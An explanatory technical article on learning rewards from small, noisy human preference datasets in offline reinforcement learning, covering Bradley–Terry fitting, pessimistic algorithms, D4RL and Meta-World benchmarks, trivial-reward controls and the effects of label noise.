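# How reward learning from small, noisy preference datasets fails in offline reinforcement learning

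## What it means to learn a reward from recorded comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller, to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number attached to each action it takes. For many tasks, nobody can write a reward function that captures what they want. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour, asks which clip is better, and fits a reward function to the answers. Offline reinforcement learning replaces trial and error with training on a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so the agent does not act until training is over. A method that combines the two needs neither a hand-written reward nor a simulator, and it never lets a half-trained controller operate a real machine.

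Learning a reward from recorded comparisons also offers few chances to catch a mistake. People rarely supply more than a few hundred comparisons, some of their answers are wrong, and there is no trial run to check whether the fitted reward produces sensible behavior. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that a simulated one-legged robot, trained with an established method on 200 comparisons, stood still instead of moving forward.

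### The hopper

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, part of the documentation for a widely used simulation library, describes that robot, the hopper, as a flat figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot joined by three hinges. Its *state* is a list of 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities, including the hopper's forward speed. The state doesn't include how far the hopper has travelled. An *action* is a set of three torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1 and lasting 0.008 seconds. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, a probability distribution over actions.

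A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces from a starting position. A hopper trajectory ends after 1000 steps (eight simulated seconds), or sooner if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). At each step the simulator gives an environment reward of 1 for being upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over the trajectory. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition, in which a discount factor slightly below 1 shrinks each later reward a little more. Without discounting, the return over 1000 steps is about 1000 for a hopper that stands still and about 3000 for one that travels at two metres per second.

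In preference-based work the researchers hide the environment reward during training and bring it back only to score the result.

### The procedure

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, set out the fully offline version as a single algorithm. Its steps are these:

1. Record behaviour. The offline dataset holds states, actions and next states, without rewards. The behaviour may come from several policies, from people doing other tasks, or from random movement.
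2. Cut the trajectories into segments, short clips of consecutive states and actions.
3. Collect comparisons. A person watches two segments and marks one as better, or the two as equal. Some of the answers will be label noise, meaning that they differ from what the person's own criterion would give if applied without error.
4. Fit a reward function, usually a neural network, that takes a state and action and returns a number.
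5. Run this learned reward over the entire offline dataset, so that every recorded transition carries a reward.
6. Run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result.

Shin and colleagues choose the pairs for step 3 by training several reward networks and picking the segments for which the networks' predictions differ most. Other groups draw pairs at random.

Step 5 uses a small number of answers to assign rewards to a much larger dataset. One standard hopper dataset contains two million steps, and the public set of human labels for it contains 100 comparisons between pairs of 100-step segments. Those comparisons cover at most 20,000 steps, or one percent of the data. The network extrapolates the reward for the other 99 percent, and the policy trains on the whole dataset.

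### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison concerns a whole segment, while the algorithm in step 6 needs a number for each step. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one segment equal the difference between the two segments' summed rewards. Write R(A) for the sum of the learned rewards over segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. Then

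P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

For example, if the current reward network gives the three steps of segment A rewards of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, and the three steps of segment B rewards of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2, the totals are 3.2 for A and 2.0 for B. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77.

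Training adjusts the network to make the recorded answers more probable. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this approach to deep neural networks, and most later work keeps their cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 if the person chose A, y = 0 if they chose B and y = 0.5 if they called it a tie, the loss for one comparison is

−[y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A)].

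In the example, the loss is 0.26 if the person chose A and 1.46 if they chose B, so an unexpected answer changes the network much more than an expected one. A tie gives a loss of 0.86, which training can lower only by bringing the two sums closer together.

The comparisons also don't determine the reward's offset. Adding 5 to the reward at every step raises both sums by 15 and changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy. The offset matters for the hopper because a trajectory can end early. If every step's reward is positive, staying upright increases the total, but if every step's reward is negative, a quick fall can give a higher total than staying upright.

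The loss also does not determine how a segment's total reward is divided among its steps. Giving A the rewards 3.2, 0 and 0 would predict this answer equally well. Only other comparisons, and the network's tendency to give similar states similar rewards, help narrow down which step deserved the credit, and with 100 comparisons they may not narrow it down much.

### Why offline training needs pessimism

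Once every transition has a reward, the problem looks like ordinary reinforcement learning. Many standard algorithms estimate a *value* for each action in each state, which is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy from then on. They estimate this value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. This causes trouble because finding the best action requires comparing all possible next actions, including ones that appear nowhere in the data.

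Suppose that in some state the recorded torques are worth 50 and the network estimates them correctly. Ten other torques, untried in that state, are worth 40 each, but the network's estimates for them range from 25 to 55. The maximum is 55, so the policy favours a torque worth only 40, and the inflated value passes into the estimate for each earlier state in turn. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the outcome as gross overestimation, which the policy then exploits.

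An agent that trains by live trials would make the same error, but it would then try the torque, receive 40 and correct itself. Offline training removes that correction, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Reusing old data is a problem mainly when no new data arrive.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assigning low value to behaviour that the offline dataset hardly covers. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of theoretical guarantees, explains the reason for this in terms of coverage, the range of states and actions that a dataset contains. A live learner can widen its coverage by exploring, but an offline learner is limited to the recorded data. If the data miss the states that a good policy would visit, no amount of computation can recover that policy without further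 assumptions.

Algorithms put pessimism into practice in different ways. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates methods that hold the policy close to the recorded behaviour from methods that deliberately underestimate future reward. Five algorithms come up repeatedly in the experiments on learned rewards:

- Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the state, and ignores rewards altogether.
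- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) also imitates recorded actions, but gives more weight to those that led to better returns than usual for their state. Shin and colleagues show that it reduces to behaviour cloning when all rewards are zero, so even a trivial reward, one with no task information, can yield a competent policy if the recorded behaviour was competent.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty that pushes down the estimated values of actions the policy would choose and pushes up those of actions in the data.
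- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values using only actions that occur in the data, and so never has to guess at the value of an untried one.
- Decision Transformer treats a trajectory as a sequence, like text, and trains a model to produce the next action given the past and a target return. At test time the user asks for a high return.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, CQL's estimate of the policy's value is a lower bound on its true value, as measured by the rewards written into the dataset. If those rewards came from a learned reward that is wrong about well-recorded behaviour, CQL will maximise the wrong quantity despite its pessimism.

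### The usual test bed

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulators released so that researchers could compare offline algorithms on the same data. In three of its tasks, a hopper, a two-legged walker (walker2d) or a flat running figure (halfcheetah) has to move forward. Others involve steering a ball or a four-legged robot through a maze (Maze2D and AntMaze), manipulating a pen with a simulated hand, or operating kitchen appliances.

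For the locomotion tasks the name of the dataset tells how good the recorded behaviour is:

| Dataset | Source of the behaviour | Hopper steps |
|---|---|---|
| random | an untrained policy | 1,000,000 |
| medium | a partly trained policy | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | everything recorded while training up to the medium level | 200,920 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert and weaker behaviour | 2,000,000 |

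The step counts come from the original release. The maze datasets instead test what Fu and colleagues call stitching. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, a good algorithm should find the way from A to C even though no recorded trajectory covers the whole route.

To compare tasks with very different returns, Fu and colleagues convert each result into a normalised score:

100 × (return − return of random actions) / (return of an expert − return of random actions).

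Random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100. Scores above 100 are possible because the expert is only a well-trained agent. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) still reports these scores on the same locomotion tasks.

D4RL contains no human judgements. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected the most widely reused labels for *Preference Transformer*, which also proposes a reward network that can take earlier steps of a segment into account. For hopper and walker2d, they collected 500 comparisons on the medium-replay data and 100 on the medium-expert data. For AntMaze, they collected 100 in the medium maze and 1000 in the large one. Each segment is 100 steps long and is shown as a three-second clip. For hopper, 100 steps cover 0.8 seconds of simulated motion, so the labeller sees it at roughly a quarter of its natural speed and judges perhaps one hop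 at a time.

The researchers, who knew the tasks well, labelled the comparisons themselves. Their instructions for hopper were to prefer the segment that moved further right with little energy, to mark down an unsteady landing even if that segment went further, and to settle near-ties by distance. These criteria are close to the environment reward but not identical to it, so a policy that followed them faithfully could lose a few points on a score that counts only environment reward.

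Scores also differ between studies. On hopper-medium-replay, IQL with the environment reward scored 83 in the experiments of Kim and colleagues and 100 in those of An and colleagues. With Preference Transformer's learned reward, it scored 85 in the first study and 60 in the second. Comparisons within one paper are therefore safer than comparisons between papers, where differences of ten or twenty points mean little. An and colleagues left out AntMaze, citing a serious bug in its simulator code.

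### Fully offline and partly live studies

Every study in this field runs the finished policy in a simulator to score it. The studies differ in whether the policy also acts during training, and whether people keep answering questions while it does.

Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network and policy together while the agent acted in its environment and people compared clips of its latest behaviour. When the policy began behaving oddly in ways the network overvalued, labellers could compare clips of that behaviour, and their answers lowered its reward. The researchers found that collecting comparisons this way prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

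Other studies fit the reward once from recorded data, then train the policy in live trials with that reward held fixed. Fully offline studies allow no new comparisons or live trials.

| Arrangement | New comparisons during training | Live trials during training | Errors that training can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live throughout | yes | yes | in the reward and in the values |
| Frozen reward, live policy | no | yes | in the values only |
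| Fully offline | no | no | neither |

A single paper can use both offline and live training. Kim and colleagues trained their locomotion and maze policies offline, but their best-known demonstration, a hopper performing double backflips after 300 comparisons, used live training with a fresh batch of 100 comparisons every 10,000 steps. It is therefore weak evidence of what 300 comparisons can achieve on a fixed dataset. Shin and colleagues provide better evidence. From recordings of a ball moving between random points, and without live trials, they trained a policy that circles the arena counter-clockwise, although no recorded segment contains a full circle.

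If a policy trained on a frozen reward fails despite plenty of live trials, the reward is probably at fault, because the trials would have exposed bad value estimates. A fully offline failure could come from the reward, the value estimates or missing coverage. To separate these causes, researchers train the same algorithm on the same data using the environment reward instead. In Kim and colleagues' hopper-medium-replay experiments, IQL scored 83 with the environment reward and 12 with a plain reward network fitted to the 500 human comparisons. The plain network's results varied widely over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 30, but this variation doesn't explain a gap that large. The recordings and the algorithm were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the learned reward.

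## Testing whether the recorded data need a reward at all

Training the same algorithm with the environment reward, as Kim and colleagues did on hopper-medium-replay, gives a ceiling for measuring how much performance the learned reward loses. Researchers also need a floor, because on some datasets an agent performs well whatever rewards it is trained on. A high score on those datasets is no evidence that the reward network learned anything from the comparisons. To find the floor, researchers replace the rewards with numbers unrelated to the task, train the same algorithm again, and score the result on the environment reward as usual.

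This control uses no human answers, so a team can run it before collecting any. Scoring it requires a simulator and a known environment reward, so it is more suitable for testing benchmarks than real projects.

### What to put in place of the reward

Researchers have used four replacements:

- Zero for every transition.
- A constant. Shin and colleagues use the dataset's average reward. On a task that can end early, a constant is not entirely uninformative, because AWR then gives more weight to long trajectories if the constant is positive and to short ones if it is negative. With CQL on hopper-medium-replay, the constant led to a return of 1970 and zero to only 564, against 2484 for the environment reward.
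- Random numbers. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, draw a separate number between 0 and 1 for each transition. The draws average 0.5, so over a large dataset they should act much like a positive constant with noise on top.
- The environment reward with its sign reversed. This is not a trivial reward, since it contains all the information about the task and points the wrong way. An agent that still performs well must owe its behaviour to something other than the reward.

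### An audit of 17 datasets

Shin and colleagues ran the zero and constant controls on 17 D4RL datasets, with three runs per setting. They used AWR, CQL and two older algorithms, BCQ and BEAR, that hold the policy close to the recorded actions. They summarise each dataset with a degradation percentage:

degradation = 100 × max(E − best, 0) / (E − worst).

E is the return after training on the environment reward. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of three other returns: one from training with the constant reward, one from training with zero reward, and one labelled "random". The random return is −285.8 for all five halfcheetah datasets and all four algorithms, so it evidently comes from taking random actions, not from training on random rewards.

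In maze2d-umaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a small maze, AWR earned 104.4 with the environment reward, 56.5 with a constant reward and 55.0 with a zero reward, while random actions earned 49.5. The degradation is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5) = 47.9 / 54.9, or 87 percent. On hopper-medium, AWR earned 1192.8 with the constant reward, more than the 1152.1 it earned with the environment reward. The numerator is therefore negative, so the formula replaces it with zero and the degradation is 0 percent.

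The AWR results for some of the datasets were as follows. Flow-merge is a traffic-control task in which cars merge onto a highway.

| Dataset | Degradation | Environment reward | Zero | Constant | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87.3% | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| flow-merge-random | 57.7% | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 |
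| halfcheetah-random | 20.0% | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4.6% | 4138.2 | 3830.2 | 3934.7 | −285.8 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 1.2% | 623.0 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 18.3 |
| hopper-medium | 0.0% | 1152.1 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 18.3 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 0.0% | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 |

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20 percent and kept the first four datasets in the table and one of the three kitchen datasets for their main experiments. In the maze recordings, the ball travels between randomly chosen points, so imitating them doesn't reveal which destination matters. In the recordings of medium or expert locomotion, nearly everything the robot does is some form of running or hopping forward, so imitation alone already earns most of the achievable reward.

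The threshold is a judgement call. An earlier workshop version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), set it at 25 percent, which would exclude halfcheetah-random based on the figures above.

A low percentage is also harder to interpret than a high one, because it can mean either that the trivial reward did well or that the environment reward did badly. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR earned 467.8 with the environment reward, far below the 4096 it earned on halfcheetah-medium, which records weaker behaviour. Training failed under every reward, so we can learn little about the data from its 0 percent. BEAR gives clearer evidence on the same recordings, where it earned 11,329 with the environment reward and 11,269 with the constant reward.

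A dataset's degradation percentage also depends on the algorithm. Halfcheetah-medium-replay looks insensitive to reward with AWR, where the degradation is 4.6 percent, but with CQL the return fell from 5603 to 1145 with the constant reward and to −512 with zero reward. For algorithms other than AWR the paper divides by E alone, which gives 79.6 percent for CQL. The original formula gives 73 percent. AWR only reweights recorded actions, which limits the damage a bad reward can do. CQL can move further from the recorded data, so it can gain more from a good reward and lose more from a bad one.

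The paper's results show why learned rewards need to be compared with trivial ones. On a scale where random actions score 0 and AWR with the environment reward scores 100, the best of the paper's query-selection methods scored 94 on hopper-medium. A constant reward scored 104, so the 94 is little evidence that the method learned a useful reward. The best method's score of 86 on maze2d-medium is much stronger evidence, because both trivial rewards left the agent doing worse than random actions there.

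### The survival instinct

The link between AWR and imitation explains why an agent trained on a trivial reward can match the recorded behaviour, but not why one trained on a wrong reward sometimes does far better. On hopper-medium the recorded behaviour has a normalised score of 44 and behaviour cloning scores 53. Li and colleagues trained ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, on the same data with zero reward, and it scored 94.

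Their explanation is that pessimism acts as a constraint by giving the policy an incentive to stay within the recorded states and actions over the long term. They call this incentive a survival instinct.

A small grid world illustrates this. An agent earns +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recordings are poor and don't cover the whole grid. Recording stopped whenever a trajectory touched lava. The other trajectories ran until the end of the episode, and an agent that reached the key could stay there permanently. Li and colleagues trained a simple tabular algorithm on this data with zero, random and negated rewards. The algorithm starts with the lowest possible value everywhere. It then works backwards through the episode, and for each recorded action it subtracts a penalty from its estimated value. The penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times that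 action appears in the data for that cell.

Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten steps remain, every label is zero, and the penalty for a step that occurs n times in the data is exactly 1/√n. If every step on a route to the key occurs 100 times, the route incurs ten penalties of 0.1, for a value of −1. The recordings end after a step into the lava, with nine steps remaining. The algorithm has no data for those nine steps, so they keep their minimum total value of −9. The route to the key therefore has a much higher value, even though the labels give no reward for reaching the key.

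In the experiment, all three wrong rewards led to the same policy, which solved the task. Behaviour cloning failed because it copies the actions that are common in each cell, including those that lead toward the lava a few steps later.

The general result has the same structure. Let c(s, a) be 0 if the action a occurs in the data for state s, and 1 if it does not. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm trained on some reward r then approximately solves this problem:

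maximise the expected return under r, subject to an expected total of c no greater than 0.

Since c is never negative, only a policy that never leaves the data satisfies the constraint. The proof uses the fact that many reward functions agree with the labels on every recorded transition and differ elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has to do reasonably well under all of them, including one that subtracts a huge amount for every step outside the data. A policy can do well under that function only by staying within the data.

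Whether this leads to good behaviour depends on the data. Li and colleagues say that a dataset has a positive bias if, among the policies that stay inside it, those that do well on the wrong reward also do well on the environment reward. Data from an optimal policy are the extreme case, since a policy can stay inside them only by acting optimally. The theorem also requires the data to include the states and actions that an optimal policy would visit.

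The proofs cover ATAC, a related algorithm called PSPI and several others, but not IQL, CQL or Decision Transformer. Those three are more common in preference-based work, and the evidence that they have a survival instinct comes from experiments.

### Length bias in the hopper and walker data

In the grid world, longer recorded trajectories come closer to the goal, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. The hopper and walker2d datasets also have a length bias, because a trajectory ends when the robot falls. In hopper-medium, a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length. A policy that stays within those recordings for 1000 steps has to behave like the longest trajectories, which also have the highest scores. The average recorded trajectory lasts 457 steps. ATAC's policy averaged 808 steps with the environment reward and just under 1000 with zero reward.

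The bias is weaker in the medium-replay datasets, which contain behaviour from many policies. Halfcheetah has no length bias, since its trajectories always last 1000 steps.

The researchers trained about 16,000 agents. They ran five algorithms on 15 locomotion datasets from D4RL and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World simulator, and averaged each reported score over ten runs. They also ran ATAC and PSPI on 16 safety datasets, with three runs each. The table below shows some of the normalised locomotion scores. For the "falls removed" column, the researchers deleted the transitions in which the robot falls and trained with the environment reward.

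| Dataset | Algorithm | Environment reward | Environment reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| walker2d-medium | CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
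| halfcheetah-medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | IQL | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |

On hopper-medium, wrong rewards did not hurt ATAC's performance, even when the labels penalised every step that the hopper spent upright and moving. An agent trained online with that reward would soon learn that falling ends the penalties. The offline agent cannot learn this, in part because Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the hopper and walker2d data before training on wrong rewards. They did so because a policy could otherwise fall over and still stay within the data.

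The deletion complicates the comparison, because wrong-reward agents differ from ordinary ones in their data as well as their labels. The "falls removed" column separates the two effects. Removing the falls makes little difference to ATAC but can greatly affect IQL and CQL. CQL scored 2.0 on walker2d-medium with zero reward, but it scored only 2.1 with the environment reward once the falls were removed. The low IQL and CQL scores on hopper and walker2d are therefore poor evidence that these algorithms need a good reward. The researchers suspect that value estimates become less stable when the data contain no end points.

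However, for every algorithm except Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, and chose the setting that scored best on the environment reward. A team without the environment reward could not do this. The wrong-reward scores are therefore closer to the best these algorithms can do than to what a user would typically get.

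### Where wrong rewards fail

ATAC's score on hopper-medium-replay dropped from about 100 to between 48 and 77. This is clear evidence that the reward matters there, since removing the falls barely changed ATAC's score. The replay data contain many ways of staying upright, and only some involve travelling. PSPI with the negated reward kept the hopper upright for the full 1000 steps in every run and scored 31, about what a hopper earns by staying in place.

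In halfcheetah-medium-expert, the expert's trajectories are not longer than the weaker policy's, so staying inside the data does not favor the expert. ATAC and IQL both scored more than 90 with the environment reward and about 40 with its negative, which is close to the weaker policy's score. Robots don't fall in halfcheetah, so the missing transitions cannot explain the gap between the two scores.

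Decision Transformer showed no such drop, scoring between 78 and 81 on the same dataset with every reward, right or wrong. It uses the reward only to set its target return, so a study that relied on it for this dataset would find almost no difference between a perfect learned reward and a useless one.

The failures lead to the conclusion, contrary to common advice, that a varied dataset can make results worse when the reward is unreliable. Li and colleagues point out that variety gives a policy more ways to behave badly while staying inside the data. Researchers usually want offline data to be as varied as possible because variety also raises the best score that a policy can reach.

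### Putting a number on the bias

Li and colleagues propose an estimate of positive data bias that anyone can compute from three training runs:

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negative), 0).

J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three terms are the returns after training on zero, random and negated rewards. A rough calculation can use ATAC's normalised scores in place of returns, with J* set to 100. On hopper-medium the lowest of the three scores is 91.5, which is 8.5 below J*, so the estimate is 100 / 8.5, or about 12. On hopper-medium-replay it is 100 / 51.9, or 1.9, and on halfcheetah-medium-expert it is 1.7. On hopper-expert even the lowest of the three scores is above 100, so the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite.

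A low bias estimate does not guarantee that a better reward would help. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scored 2.2 with each of the three wrong rewards, which gives an estimate of 1.02, almost the minimum, but it also scored 2.2 with the environment reward. The bias estimate compares performance under wrong rewards with the best possible behaviour, while the degradation percentage compares performance under trivial rewards with what the same algorithm achieves with correct labels. Judging a learned reward requires the second comparison, and also an environment-reward score high enough that the algorithm could score noticeably lower with a worse reward.

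### Useful robustness or a confound

The survival instinct is useful to someone who wants a working robot. Li and colleagues describe offline training as doubly robust, since it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. They suggest steering an agent by choosing which recordings it trains on. In one experiment they deleted every transition that violated a safety rule and trained ATAC on the rest with no other precautions. ATAC stayed within the permitted level of violations on nine of 16 tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety algorithm on each task. On the four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's violations reached three to six times the permitted level.

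The same effect confounds tests of reward-learning methods. A reward network could learn nothing from its comparisons and still produce a policy that does well on the hopper task. If researchers test two methods on data with a strong positive bias, both will score well, and the remaining difference may depend more on how each method interacts with the algorithm's pessimism than on the quality of the rewards.

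These readings are compatible, but the robustness helps preference learning only when people want the behaviour that the recordings already favour. People are often asked to compare segments because they want something else, such as the counter-clockwise circles in Shin and colleagues' maze experiment. Li and colleagues also warn that the bias can conflict with what the user wants, and then even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

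### Recordings on which trivial rewards fail

Two sets of Meta-World data show that the bias comes from the recordings rather than the task. Meta-World simulates a robot arm that presses buttons, opens drawers and closes boxes. Li and colleagues recorded 110 trajectories per task from a scripted controller, most of them with added noise. They also changed the simulator to end a trajectory with a special marker when the arm succeeds, which gives the data a form of length bias. On closing a box, IQL succeeded 58 percent of the time with the environment reward and 54 percent with a reward of zero.

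Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) wanted recordings that would expose a bad reward. For *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents online, saved everything the agents did, and stopped when success rates were around 50 percent. They then ran IQL with the environment reward and with the three wrong rewards of Li and colleagues. On the box-closing task, IQL now succeeded 93 percent of the time with the environment reward and less than 1 percent of the time with a zero reward.

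They also fitted a plain reward network to 500 comparisons on each of their eight tasks. Setting those results beside the controls gives the following success rates, in percent, for IQL:

| Task | Environment reward | Zero | Random | Negative | Plain network, 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 98.1 |
| sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 79.8 |
| lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 50.5 |
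| dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 50.2 |
| box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 24.8 |
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

On the last three tasks, the network did no better than zero reward. Its 24.8 percent on sweep-into is therefore no sign that the policy learned anything from the network, though without the zero-reward control it would look like partial success that more comparisons might improve. Doubling the comparisons to 1000 raised the figure only to 26.1 percent. Human mistakes cannot be the cause, because Choi and colleagues computed the labels from the environment reward. Nor can the recordings, because IQL reached 79 percent on them with the environment reward. On the same three tasks, the paper's own method, which places segments in ranked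 lists, reached between 49 and 79 percent with 500 answers, so a budget of that size can be enough.

### Which datasets can expose a bad reward

The clearest choice is Choi and colleagues' recordings with IQL, followed by the Maze2D datasets with AWR or CQL. Among the standard locomotion datasets, halfcheetah-medium-expert works with ATAC or IQL, but not with Decision Transformer. Hopper-medium and the expert datasets are poor choices with most algorithms.

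The public human labels from Kim and colleagues are for other datasets, where the need for a reward is less clear. On walker2d-medium-expert, in the experiments of Li and colleagues, IQL scored 111 with the environment reward and 106 with zero reward, and behaviour cloning scored 103. A score above 100 there is therefore very little evidence about the quality of a method's reward. Hopper-medium-replay is more promising, given ATAC's large drop. With IQL, though, the deleted falls make the comparison invalid, so the zero-reward score of 16.5 can't be used as a baseline for the 12 that Kim and colleagues' plain network scored. Getting that baseline would require a zero-reward run in the same code with the falls left in. Neither audit of D4RL included AntMaze, for which Kim and colleagues collected 1100 of their human comparisons.

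## Collecting comparisons and measuring their noise

A team whose recordings do need a reward has to decide which pairs of segments to show people and how much to trust their answers. These decisions are connected because the pairs that a selection rule ranks as most informative are often those people answer least reliably.

### How scripted labellers make mistakes

Human answers are expensive, so most experiments replace the person with a script that reads the environment reward and makes errors by a fixed rule. The usual rules come from B-Pref, a benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021). *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates B-Pref's five rules and chooses two strengths for each. In the table, R(A) is segment A's total under the labeller's own criterion.

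| Error | Rule for a pair of segments | Milder | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip | Reverse the answer with probability e | e = 0.10 | e = 0.20 |
| Inconsistent choice | Prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| Short-sightedness | Shrink each step's reward by a factor λ for every step that follows it | λ = 0.90 | λ = 0.85 |
| Skipped pair | Give no answer when both segments are poor | 10% dropped | 25% dropped |
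| Tie | Answer "equal" when the totals differ by less than δ | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.20 |

The error strengths apply to a slightly different set-up, in which a scripted user rates a single clip as good or bad. The script compares the clip's score with a threshold of 0.5 instead of a second clip's score, and it drops labels at random instead of only for poor clips. For each label, Kim, Lee and colleagues draw one of the five errors and apply it. The milder setting alters 16 percent of the labels and the stronger one 28 percent.

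The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that labellers choose inconsistently, so inconsistency doesn't bias the fit. A lower β only shrinks the fitted reward and raises the number of answers needed. Short-sightedness is harder to correct by collecting more answers. With λ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 percent of the labeller's weight, but the fitted model weights all 50 steps equally. Skipping poor pairs leaves the network with few comparisons among bad behaviours, which a policy may later need to avoid.

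The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Kim, Lee and colleagues use scores from 0 to 1, so with β = 1 even a perfect clip gets the label "good" with a probability of only 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62 percent, which is close to a coin toss. This one type of error accounts for roughly half of the labels altered in the milder setting.

The threshold for calling a tie also has to suit the task. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) treat two segments as equal if their total rewards differ by less than 5 percent of the average segment's total. They dropped this rule for a task in which a point has to reach a goal in a maze, because reward is so rare in those recordings that nearly every pair would have been a tie.

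Noise percentages aren't comparable between papers either. At 20 percent noise, Choi and colleagues reverse a fifth of the clear answers, while Yang, Hsu and colleagues replace a fifth of them with either the reverse answer or a tie. If those two replacements are equally likely, the average label for a clear pair falls from 1 to 0.85, the same as if 15 percent of the clear answers were reversed.

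### What random flips do to the fitted reward

Let P be the probability that the labeller would prefer segment A if no answers were flipped, and let e be the flip rate. An observer sees "A" either because the labeller preferred A and the answer survived, or because the labeller preferred B and the answer was reversed. The observed probability is therefore

P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e.

A reward network that fits the answers well will match this probability, not P. Even if everyone would choose A, so that P = 1, the observed probability is only 1 − e. Under the Bradley–Terry model the difference between the two segments' summed rewards equals the log-odds, so for a clear preference the fitted difference can't exceed

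ln((1 − e) / e).

Without flips there is no limit. Dividing by 100 gives the average difference per step for 100-step segments:

| Flip rate | Largest supported difference | Per step | Clean answers worth the same as 500 noisy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.022 | 320 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.014 | 180 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.004 | 20 |

The last column comes from the factor 1 − 2e, which shrinks the gap between the observed probability and one half. Detecting the smaller gap takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many answers. This holds for pairs that the labeller finds close; the loss is greater for clear pairs.

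Rescaling the learned rewards before policy training doesn't undo the compression, because flipped labels shrink large differences more than small ones. If two pairs have true differences of 1 and 5, a 20 percent flip rate reduces the fitted differences to 0.57 and 1.36, so their ratio falls from 5 to 2.4. Rescaling also magnifies the network's other errors.

In this formula, the observed probability rises with P as long as e is below one half, so random flips never reverse a preference when answers are unlimited. With only a few hundred answers, each pair usually gets a single label, and a large network may memorise wrong labels instead of matching the long-run frequencies. The limit then no longer holds, and the network may give a large reward difference in the wrong direction.

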